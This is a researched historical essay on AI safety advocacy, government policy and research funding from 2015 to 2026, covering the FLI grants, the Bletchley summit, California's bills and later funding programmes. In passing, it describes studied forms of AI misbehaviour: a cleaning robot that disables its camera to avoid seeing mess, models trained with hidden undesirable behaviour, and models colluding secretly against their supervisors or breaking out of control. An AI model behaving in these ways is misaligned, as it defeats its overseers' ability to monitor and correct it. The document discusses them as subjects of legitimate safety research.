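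Most of the grants were small. Many ran for three years at an average of about $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) notes that this is less than the organization would expect a single graduate student to cost. The Future of Life Institute had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading universities withdrew. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), this may partly explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all the advanced AI that followed.

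By 2017 the institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme. Open Philanthropy judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It had also become more worried that academics would describe their existing work as safety research and carry on as before, in which case some of the money would not have changed what they studied.

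The letter's clearest effect on a public body was at the US National Science Foundation. An official there contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell then persuaded the foundation to include similar language in a call for research proposals on systems that monitor and assess themselves. This brought safety into ordinary government funding, but it did not make extinction a government priority.

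### How Open Philanthropy changed its mind

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. Without this addition, about eight of the 37 projects would probably have gone unfunded. The decision to contribute mattered more than the amount, because the foundation later became the field's largest funder. Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, explained his reasons in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016).

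Karnofsky had heard the argument about AI risk in 2007 and published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. He assumed that if the danger were real, experts in AI would say so, and took their silence to mean that they had good counterarguments. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met people who worked in AI. He learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking silly, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

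Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule *Superintelligence*. Instead, the book won praise from public figures, Russell agreed with its central worry, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. The meeting in Puerto Rico convinced him that AI researchers took the book's concerns seriously, but he thought the open letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of the book. Progress in AI also influenced him. Deep learning made systems harder to inspect than he had hoped, and reinforcement learning made it seem easier to build a machine that pursues goals than one that only gives advice.

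Private persuasion therefore best explains this decision, and progress in AI is a strong second explanation. Publicity could even have discouraged the foundation, because Open Philanthropy looks for neglected causes and Karnofsky wondered whether the letter and Musk's gift meant that AI risk no longer qualified. In May 2016, he announced that the subject would be a major priority that year. He argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that efforts to raise the subject's profile had contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which might lead to premature regulation. He estimated at least a 10% chance that AI capable of transforming society as much as the industrial revolution did would be developed within 20 years.

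Private persuasion among friends may reinforce their mistakes. GiveWell disclosed that two of its analysts shared a house with the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky acknowledged the risk of an "echo chamber", and in early 2016 his team asked 35 AI researchers for their views. Twenty-five agreed to talk, and fewer of them were strongly sceptical than he had expected. But a few well-known researchers who he thought might be very sceptical declined, so the conversations probably made the field look more sympathetic than it was.

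### OpenAI and the new university centres

Musk's next large commitment was to OpenAI, a laboratory that began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would build advanced AI itself and try to make it safe. Its founders included Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had also been in Puerto Rico. Karnofsky reported that by May 2016 Musk was concentrating his time and much of his money on OpenAI.

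A few people's fears about who would control the technology, together with rapid progress in deep learning, explain OpenAI's founding better than public alarm does. Emails that emerged in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show that Sam Altman, another founder, wrote to him in May 2015 that AI was almost certainly coming and that someone other than Google should build it first. OpenAI also shows that worry about a danger can lead people to fund more of what they fear. It hired safety researchers, but it also became one of the companies racing to build the most capable systems.

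The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell founded in August 2016, is a clearer case of private persuasion. Open Philanthropy paid to establish it with a grant of about $5.6 million, nearly as large as the entire 2015 competition. Two of Russell's collaborators there, Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, had also won awards in 2015. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes one of Russell's simpler illustrations of the problem, in which a machine told to clean a bathroom uses a white dress as a rag because it does not know what the dress is worth.

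The founding of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is harder to explain, since its money came from a general academic charity. The letter and the publicity may each have helped by making the subject respectable. But the new centre was launched by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose staff had wanted to study AI since 2012 and did not need the letter or the publicity to give them the idea.

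### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone in setting research objectives. The paper described how a machine-learning system might cause accidents, often using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or switch off its camera so it sees no mess. It might also experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket, or fail in a factory because it had learned to clean offices.

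Progress in AI explains "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" better than public attention does. By 2016 reinforcement learning systems could teach themselves to play video games, so researchers could study unintended behavior in working software. The paper also owed something to the people the 2015 grant competition had brought together. Two of its six authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had received grants of $50,000 and $88,050, and a third, Dario Amodei, had helped to judge the applications. Like the open letter, the paper appealed to researchers who had no interest in superintelligence. It argued that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios.

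## The 2023 warnings, the Bletchley summit and the policy reversal of 2025

In 2015 and 2016 advocates of AI safety research gained support partly by keeping extinction out of the documents they asked colleagues to sign. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. Within six months Britain had held an international summit on AI, the British and American governments had both announced institutes to test new models, and President Biden had ordered companies to report on their most powerful systems. By the end of February 2025 President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Britain had removed "safety" from its institute's name. These events are hard to explain as public alarm followed by a loss of interest, because Britain had begun its programme before the statement appeared, and surveys show no general fall in public concern around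 the time of the reversal.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS that the chatbot had reached 100 million monthly users by January, faster growth than any earlier consumer application. People who had never heard of Bostrom could now see what AI could do, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings that followed on public awareness from the effect of the product.

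The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, was much more specific than the institute's 2015 letter. Its signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not have covered other AI research or products already on the market.

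Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March, and the institute had counted 27,565 by 5 May. Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, who had worked on the subject for a decade, also signed. The letter does not contain the word "extinction", but one of its questions is whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". As in 2015, people signed for different reasons. Musk feared for humanity's survival, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus was more worried about propaganda. None of the leading companies announced a pause, and in July Musk launched his own AI company.

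Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google at the start of May so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He had not signed the letter. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he thought scientists should make sure they can control AI before expanding it further, and that he feared convincing hoaxes. Hinton made no formal demand, but he said that part of him regretted his life's work, and he had less to gain from saying so than an entrepreneur with a rival product.

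On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed.

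Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the March letter, which asked for a halt to some of their own work. The statement called for the risk to be made a priority but didn't specify what anyone should fund, ban or build, so a company could sign it without changing what it did. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes the organisers' more limited aim of opening up discussion and showing experts who privately took severe risks seriously that many others did too. Many Americans were already concerned. The organisers' press release cites an earlier poll in which 61% said AI threatened humanity's future.

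### Britain before and after 30 May

Britain's programme began mainly as economic policy. On 13 March 2023, in a review of foreign and defence policy, the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a press release of 24 April, put growth first. The money would fund infrastructure and AI for public services, so that Britain would have "sovereign" capability and businesses would adopt the technology. Ministers also promised safety and reliability, largely because they expected people to avoid systems they didn't trust. A white paper on regulation, also published in March, mentioned existential risk in a single phrase, describing it as high in impact but low in probability.

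On 24 May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The government thus referred to existential threats in an official document six days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement.

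TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account of the meeting, based on two people with knowledge of it. After some polite talk about the economy, Sunak asked why his visitors had signed a statement that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. But that statement had not yet been published. The two people may have merged separate conversations, or Sunak may have seen the text early, since the three men must have signed it before it came out. In that case, it influenced him before it received public attention. According to TIME, he also invited them to a summit in November and got them to agree to let officials test new models before release. If so, both plans predate the statement's publication, though the sources may also have misremembered when these were discussed.

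| Date in 2023 | British step | Could the statement of 30 May have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Government announces the taskforce | No |
| 24 April | Taskforce gets £100 million | No |
| 24 May | Sunak and company heads discuss "existential threats" | Only if he saw it before publication |
| 7–8 June | Government announces the summit | Possibly, unless he had already planned it by 24 May |
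| 12 June | Sunak announces early access to models | Possibly, with the same doubt |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce | It may have affected the choice, but the post already existed |
| 7 September | Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce | Possibly |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute | Possibly |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit | Possibly |

The statement affected how ministers explained their policy. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that, on the day it appeared, Sunak said people would be concerned by reports of an existential risk and that he wanted to reassure them. The government announced the summit just over a week later, to coincide with his visit to the White House. The announcement, reprinted in Business News Wales' *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023),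 mentioned the experts' warning of the week before. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at that time as "in a state of panic".

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who represented Sunak at the summit, gave Parliament a different reason for the timing. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and that he expected 10 to 100 times that investment in the models of 2024. Nobody, including their makers, could predict what those models would be able to do. Clifford attributed both public and policymaker interest to the growing investment in AI. On that view, the investment led to both public alarm and government action, and neither depended on the other.

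The most important change after May was in the purpose of the £100 million. Ministers had announced it for infrastructure and public services, but by November it was paying researchers to find out whether AI models were dangerous. The UK government appointed Hogarth, a technology investor who had published an article in April about the dangers of "God-like AI", to chair the taskforce. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website records the taskforce's new name, and in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak presented its successor as the world's first AI safety institute. A later TIME profile of Clifford says he had helped to design the taskforce to lead AI safety research, which fits what it became better than what the April press release described.

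This is the best evidence that the warnings of 2023 changed a British priority, but it doesn't show that public attention was responsible. Hassabis briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Organisations concerned with existential risk had lobbied the government for years and had people ready to advise or join it. Sunak also enjoyed the subject. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* describes him as "in his element talking about technology". A prime minister less interested in technology might have read the same headlines in June and left the response to a junior minister.

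### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together to understand that risk. The declaration does not mention extinction. Clifford told MPs that it was a public statement rather than a treaty and created no formal obligations. According to Quartz, binding regulation was not among the summit's goals.

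On the second day, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the other two were the French company Mistral and Musk's new firm. China took part in the summit but not in this agreement, because British officials did not think they could discuss such intrusive testing with a country outside their security alliances. This agreement was also voluntary, and Clifford said the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

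The government made a firmer commitment to the institute. Emran Mian, the civil servant in charge, said it would spend £100 million on the institute by the end of the following financial year and continue at that level until the end of the decade. According to TIME, that was about ten times the budget of the institute's American counterpart. Few other results of the year's warnings involved as much money.

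After Sunak announced in June that companies would give "early or priority access" to their models, officials had to work out what this meant. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The companies refused, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model. Officials decided that they could do most of their tests through an ordinary chat window, and later admitted in private that asking for the weights had been a mistake. They still worried that a company might watch the tests and train its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to keep logs and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. For example, testers could check whether a model could help somebody make a dangerous virus by asking it for detailed advice about a harmless one.

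By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. It did not certify any as safe. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out all risks. The institute often did not publish its results or disclose whether companies had acted on them, so outsiders could not tell how much the testing had improved safety.

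The summit covered bias as well as catastrophe. In one of the taskforce's demonstrations, a chatbot gave people less ambitious advice if it had clues that they were working class. Clifford considered this a safety problem, but he said that countries disagreed about whether bias counted as one, a disagreement that became important in 2025.

### Washington and the executive order

The American government also began to act before the statement. Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading AI companies on 4 May 2023, and on 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified in July, after the statement. Between September and December Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums at which company heads, researchers and campaigners spoke to senators. One of the last was partly about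 "doomsday scenarios". The forums took up a lot of senators' time and led to a policy roadmap in May 2024, but not to a law on frontier AI.

Without waiting for Congress to legislate, President Biden issued an executive order on 30 October 2023 that relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. Probably no model then available had needed that much computing. Much of the order covered other subjects, including discrimination, privacy, jobs and visas for skilled workers. The reporting requirement was modest, but it was legally binding, unlike anything governments agreed at Bletchley two days later.

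Rivalry with Britain may have affected the timing of the American institute. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reports that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, used the summit to announce it, days after Sunak had announced the British one. In a speech in London that day, Harris said the world should address "the full spectrum" of AI's risks and not just existential threats. The Biden administration had published principles on AI and civil rights in 2022, before ChatGPT, so only parts of its programme can have been a response to the 2023 warnings. The most likely one is the reporting rule for very large models.

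Opposition was already forming in the week after Biden's order, when TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* argued that people with other intentions were exploiting those who sincerely warned of extinction.

### California's two bills

California went further than Congress. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

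The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, so the bill's connection with the extinction statement is unusually direct. But that connection runs through an organisation with lawyers and a draft, so it is little evidence about voters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Musk supported it, and Anthropic judged after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security while smaller ones did harm.

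Newsom then asked a group of academics to advise him, and exactly a year after the veto he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not forbid companies to release dangerous models, and its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the firms it mainly covers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The law counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as catastrophic, so it deals with disasters far smaller than extinction. Still, it is binding, and California, home to many of the leading AI companies, passed it while the federal government was moving in the opposite direction.

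### The reversal of 2025

Trump repealed Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three weeks later governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series. Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that France and South Korea had agreed to host an "AI safety summit". South Korea broadly kept to that plan, and at its summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to assess and manage their models' risks. France instead called its event the AI Action Summit. Vice-President J. D. Vance said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

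On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also announced an agreement under which Anthropic would help to modernise public services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, treats Paris and the renamings as one sharp turn away from safety and towards American priorities. Her evidence is strongest on language and scope. The British institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public documents and dropped phrases about unequal outcomes. An American agency told scientists working with its institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The refusal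 to sign the Paris statement is weaker evidence, at least for Britain. The statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and British officials complained that it had too little on national security, so a government very worried about extinction could also have declined to sign it.

Rachovitsa says both institutes now deal only with security, meaning threats from hackers, terrorists and other malicious people. This would leave out the danger Bostrom described, a system that escapes human control without anybody intending it. The change in Britain was probably less complete. The British institute had always spent much of its effort on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and later in 2025 it began giving grants for research on keeping AI under human control. Work on bias and other social harms, such as the demonstration about working-class users, lost the most. Critics had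 accused Sunak's government of neglecting those harms to focus on the risk of extinction.

### What survived

At Bletchley, governments had commissioned a scientific report on AI's risks, loosely modelled on the work of the IPCC, the climate panel. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump repealed the order. Bengio chaired it, about 100 experts worked on it, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers. It covers loss of control alongside cybercrime, job losses and bias. The report may have survived partly because it cost little and made no policy recommendations, so governments could support it without changing their policies.

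The British institute kept its staff, its tests and its access to companies' models. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026) summarises a speech at the fourth summit, in Delhi, in which the former prime minister said that leading companies were still working with the institute to test models before release. Other countries had copied the idea, and by late 2025 Rachovitsa counted seven more institutes. When Britain and the United States proposed renaming the institutes' network, the other members refused, and the director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

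### Fading attention or new governments

Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts that public interest will fade and that institutions founded during the alarm will outlast it. The British institute fits the prediction about institutions well, but the surveys give little support to the prediction about public interest. The Existential Risk Observatory found more unprompted awareness among Americans in December 2025 than in April 2024, and YouGov found no real fall in prompted concern among liberals or conservatives between 2023 and 2026.

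Awareness could still have dropped in 2024 and recovered the next year without the Observatory detecting it, because both national elections, Newsom's veto and the entire policy reversal took place between its two surveys. News coverage of extinction may also have declined after Bletchley while people's worries stayed the same.

A change of government is enough to explain the American reversal, even if public attention stayed the same. The Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order in its July 2024 platform, won the election in November and repealed the order on its first day in office. California, which Democrats still governed, passed SB 53 in September 2025. Californians and other Americans had used the same chatbots and mostly read the same news, so the difference between state and federal policy owes more to who was in office than to how alarmed people were. Party does not explain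 everything, because a Democratic governor had vetoed the earlier, stronger bill.

The renaming of Britain's institute fits the change of government in Washington better than the one in London. Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, having promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which on paper made it stricter than the previous government. It kept the institute's name for seven months, then changed it less than four weeks after Trump took office and three days after the Paris summit.

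Pressure on public finances is another explanation, and it predates Trump's return. The New Statesman traces Labour's commitment to AI to a cabinet meeting in November 2024, when ministers were facing spending cuts and the science minister brought in Hassabis to talk to them. Clifford, who had led the negotiations at Bletchley, was by then writing the government's plan for using AI to increase growth. British ministers seem to have discovered the cost of a remedy and lost heart, whereas Downs expected the public to do so. The promised regulation had not reached Parliament by January 2025.

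Neither government had much reason to fear that voters would punish it. In early 2025 a minister who dropped the word "safety" could expect complaints from researchers and campaigners, but hardly any lost votes. Even in the summer of 2026, when Pew asked Americans what candidates should discuss, hardly any named AI.

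## Research funding since 2023 and what it asks researchers to study

Funding for AI safety research grew fastest after governments had begun to drop the word "safety". Private funders gave about $550 million in 2025, compared with roughly $9 million for the whole field in 2017. By mid-2026 they expected to give about $1.8 billion that year. They made those plans before the warnings of September 2026, and the rising value of AI companies explains the plans better than public alarm does. In their calls for proposals, funders seldom mention extinction and mostly ask for work on control, reliability, misuse or security.

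### What the yearly totals count

The totals come from people in the field who add up grant databases and fill the gaps with guesses. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post last updated in January 2025, collects early totals from the Centre for Effective Altruism for 2017, the careers charity 80,000 Hours for 2019, and Toby Ord for 2020. It also lists 2023 grants from Open Philanthropy ($46 million), Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30 million) and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund ($4.3 million). The last two rows below are sums of the entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of funders from mid-2026.

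| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | All spending on AI safety |
| 2019 | $40 million | Spending by the effective altruism movement |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending to reduce risks from AI |
| 2023 | $80 million | AI safety grants by three funds |
| 2025 | $550 million | Grants by eight funders, including policy work |
| 2026 | $1.8 billion | What nine funders expected to give, including some work on pandemics, hacking and young people |

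The series has no total for 2016, when Open Philanthropy committed $5.6 million to Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley, and it has gaps in later years. A single gift can also distort a year's total. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, which the *Overview* leaves out of its chart. Including it would make 2021 the largest year before 2026. Multi-year grants can also distort yearly totals, because the whole sum counts in the year of the decision.

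Part of the jump after 2023 reflects a broader definition. The *Overview* covers research on risks from advanced AI, while the bulletin's $400 million for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Even so, that foundation's giving clearly grew severalfold, and it accounts for about three quarters of the increase between the two rows. Tallinn's fund gave about $34 million in 2025, roughly 86% of it for AI according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, so its spending on AI was about the same as in 2023.

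The 2026 total is even less certain. The bulletin's figure of $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, is twice what Longview directed in the first half of the year. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a guess based on the foundation's early announcements.

Government research grants are much smaller. The US National Science Foundation set aside $10 million a year for 2023 and 2024, with a quarter of the total from Open Philanthropy. Britain's main programme is worth £27 million, some of it from companies. The British government spends far more on its AI Security Institute as a whole, but much of that pays for testing models.

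These sums are tiny compared with spending on AI as a whole. EA Crux Project's *Pre-TAI Capital Deployment* estimates that companies, investors and governments committed about $470 billion to AI in 2025, or about $850 for every dollar in the safety total. It projects $340 billion to $630 billion a year for 2026 to 2028, or 190 to 350 times the $1.8 billion. These are one website's rough estimates, and they include data centres that serve ordinary customers. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives a lower ratio, 100 or 150 to one, because it compares a broader estimate of safety spending with a narrower estimate of investment in AI capabilities.

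The safety totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The *Overview* estimated this spending at about $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, by multiplying guessed team sizes by salaries and overheads. That estimate is several years old, and the companies have grown a great deal since.

### Four programmes and the risks they name

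Funders' descriptions of their programmes show what they want researchers to study. These four include two run by governments and the largest new one of 2026.

| Programme | Amount | Dates | Applications and awards | Problems named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, US | $20 million | Call February 2023, first awards October 2023 | 11 awards in the first round | Unreliable systems in unfamiliar conditions |
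| Open Philanthropy's call | About $40 million | February to April 2025 | – | AI with goals nobody gave it, loss of control |
| Alignment Project, UK | £27 million | Call July 2025, awards February 2026 | Over 800 applications, 60 awards | Misaligned AI that threatens "collective security" |
| AI Resilience, OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million in first grants | June 2026 | No open call by mid-2026 | Pandemics, cyberattacks, uncontrolled models, harm to young people |

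The American programme, the National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), treats danger in the most ordinary terms. It defines safety as qualities such as robustness, reliability under uncertainty and resilience to rare events, in settings such as hospitals, vehicles and finance. The programme description never mentions extinction or superintelligence. It comes closest in a list of silent failures that includes "competently achieving unintended objectives". For example, a warehouse robot might clear the floor quickly by stacking boxes against the fire exit. Bostrom worried about the same kind of mistake in a machine too powerful for anyone to stop. The foundation also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, so the programme largely left out misuse.

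The first awards from the National Science Foundation's program on safe AI, worth $10.9 million, went mostly to work on robots, vehicles, power grids and reinforcement learning. *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* lists one project, at Harvard, that explicitly concerns systems like ChatGPT and has "Near and Long Term" in its title. The foundation published its call for proposals on 27 February 2023, before either of that year's famous open letters about AI, so the program did not begin as a response to them. It announced the awards on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit.

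Open Philanthropy stated its fears much more explicitly. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes AI systems whose goals might come to conflict with those of their makers, and argues that once AI far exceeds human ability, the importance of avoiding undesired behaviour "will accordingly become existential". The foundation then listed 21 research areas, nearly all of which involve experiments on existing language models. In one, researchers train a model to have a hidden undesirable behaviour and test whether standard safety training removes it. In another, they test whether a monitoring system would catch several models secretly working together against their supervisors.

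Open Philanthropy starred its favourite research areas and warned applicants that it would have a high bar for three others. Two of those three were conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, the closest on the list to what Bostrom wrote about. The foundation acknowledged that its list favoured subjects its evaluators knew. It may also have thought that researchers learn more from a failed experiment than from a failed theory. Still, the preference is risky because, as the foundation itself said, many techniques that work on today's models are likely to fail when a model can outsmart the people testing it.

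Another of the foundation's calls, on AI governance, does mention extinction. The main text of the Coefficient Giving page refers to "catastrophic harm" through misuse or loss of control. In a copy on the grants website Granted AI, a footnote lists "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI" among the possible extreme risks.

The British government remained interested in the risk of losing control of AI after the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a change some read as the end of that interest. Five months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, which gave applicants six weeks to apply (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). The organisers wanted ways to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when the systems attempt them, and ways to design systems that would not make the attempt. The institute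 described this danger in terms of national security, and its *Our priority research areas* calls it a risk to "our collective security".

The programme began with £15 million and grew as partners joined. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields ranging from mathematics to economics. It funded at most one in thirteen applications, compared with about one in eight in the 2015 competition. Researchers' interest therefore seems to have grown faster than government money, although the offer of up to £1 million may also have attracted applicants. After the first round closed, the AI Security Institute said it expected to reopen applications in summer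 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers much besides alignment. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs it, recalls in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the early OpenAI team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem. He now considers that only one part of the task. The foundation chose four areas with "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". One of them, model safety, includes the possibility that models "break out" and pursue their own goals.

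Zaremba compares AI to fire and electricity, which burned down cities and electrocuted bystanders until people invented hydrants, circuit breakers and building codes. The comparison fits cyberattacks and chatbots that harm teenagers better than it fits extinction, for which it works badly because, as Bostrom warned, nobody would be left to learn from the disaster.

Some funders leave out existential risk. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for American community groups working on education, jobs and the arts. At about the same time, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered the same amount for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Neither sum is large, but the first call is weak evidence against the strongest version of the distraction argument, because funders were still offering money for work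 on AI's present effects when warnings of extinction were most prominent.

In all these cases, foundation staff or officials turned a broad fear into narrower problems before it reached researchers. This can help, because a doctoral student can make more progress on detecting a deceptive model than on "prevent extinction". But a student paid to make delivery robots reliable may never work on the danger that worried the donor.

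### Old research under a new name

Critics of such programmes complain that academics relabel what they already do. Open Philanthropy had this worry about the 2015 grants, and the label "AI safety" is broad enough to allow it. The *Overview* gives estimates of how much universities spend on AI safety with money from sources other than the usual philanthropists. These range from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on how much credit is given to neighbouring subjects such as transparency, robustness and safe reinforcement learning. A professor in one of those subjects could present existing work as AI safety by describing it differently in a grant application. Two of the National Science Foundation's first eleven awards were for safe reinforcement learning.

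Those two teams did nothing misleading, since the foundation had defined safety to include their subject. To keep out opportunists, the foundation ruled out any proposal whose safety benefits came mainly from better performance on standard tasks, and it returned proposals without review if they lacked a separate safety plan. Britain's AI Security Institute wants its Challenge Fund, a smaller scheme, to support research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to the dangers it had described. These rules will stop careless applicants, but clever ones can still write whatever justification the funder wants to read.

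Much of the research is new, which is better evidence against the complaint. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history published in 2026, finds almost nothing in the field until 2012, a burst of technical work from 2015 to 2017, and new directions between 2021 and 2024. These new directions include evaluations of dangerous abilities, methods for controlling untrusted models, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault. Nobody was doing this work in 2010, even under another name. The history counts events that its author collected, so its curves are a poor measure of how much work people did, but the order in which subjects appeared is more reliable.

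Funders seem to have shaped the research agenda by choosing among ideas that a small group of researchers had already developed, and paying for many more people to pursue them. Research on AI control and model organisms began before the large increase in grants, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals then offered money for more of it. Funders probably have the most influence over which ideas continue to have few people working on them.

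A fair test of the relabelling complaint would compare the Alignment Project's 60 grant winners with the 41 teams that were shortlisted but not funded. If both groups publish similar papers over the next few years, most of the funded work would have happened anyway. If only the winners move into new subjects, the complaint is wrong, at least for this programme.

### Whether the money followed public attention

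The National Science Foundation made its first awards eight months after its call for proposals, and the Alignment Project took nearly seven months. Neither figure includes the time officials needed to design the programmes. Any money that the extinction statement of May 2023 prompted would therefore have reached researchers mostly in 2024.

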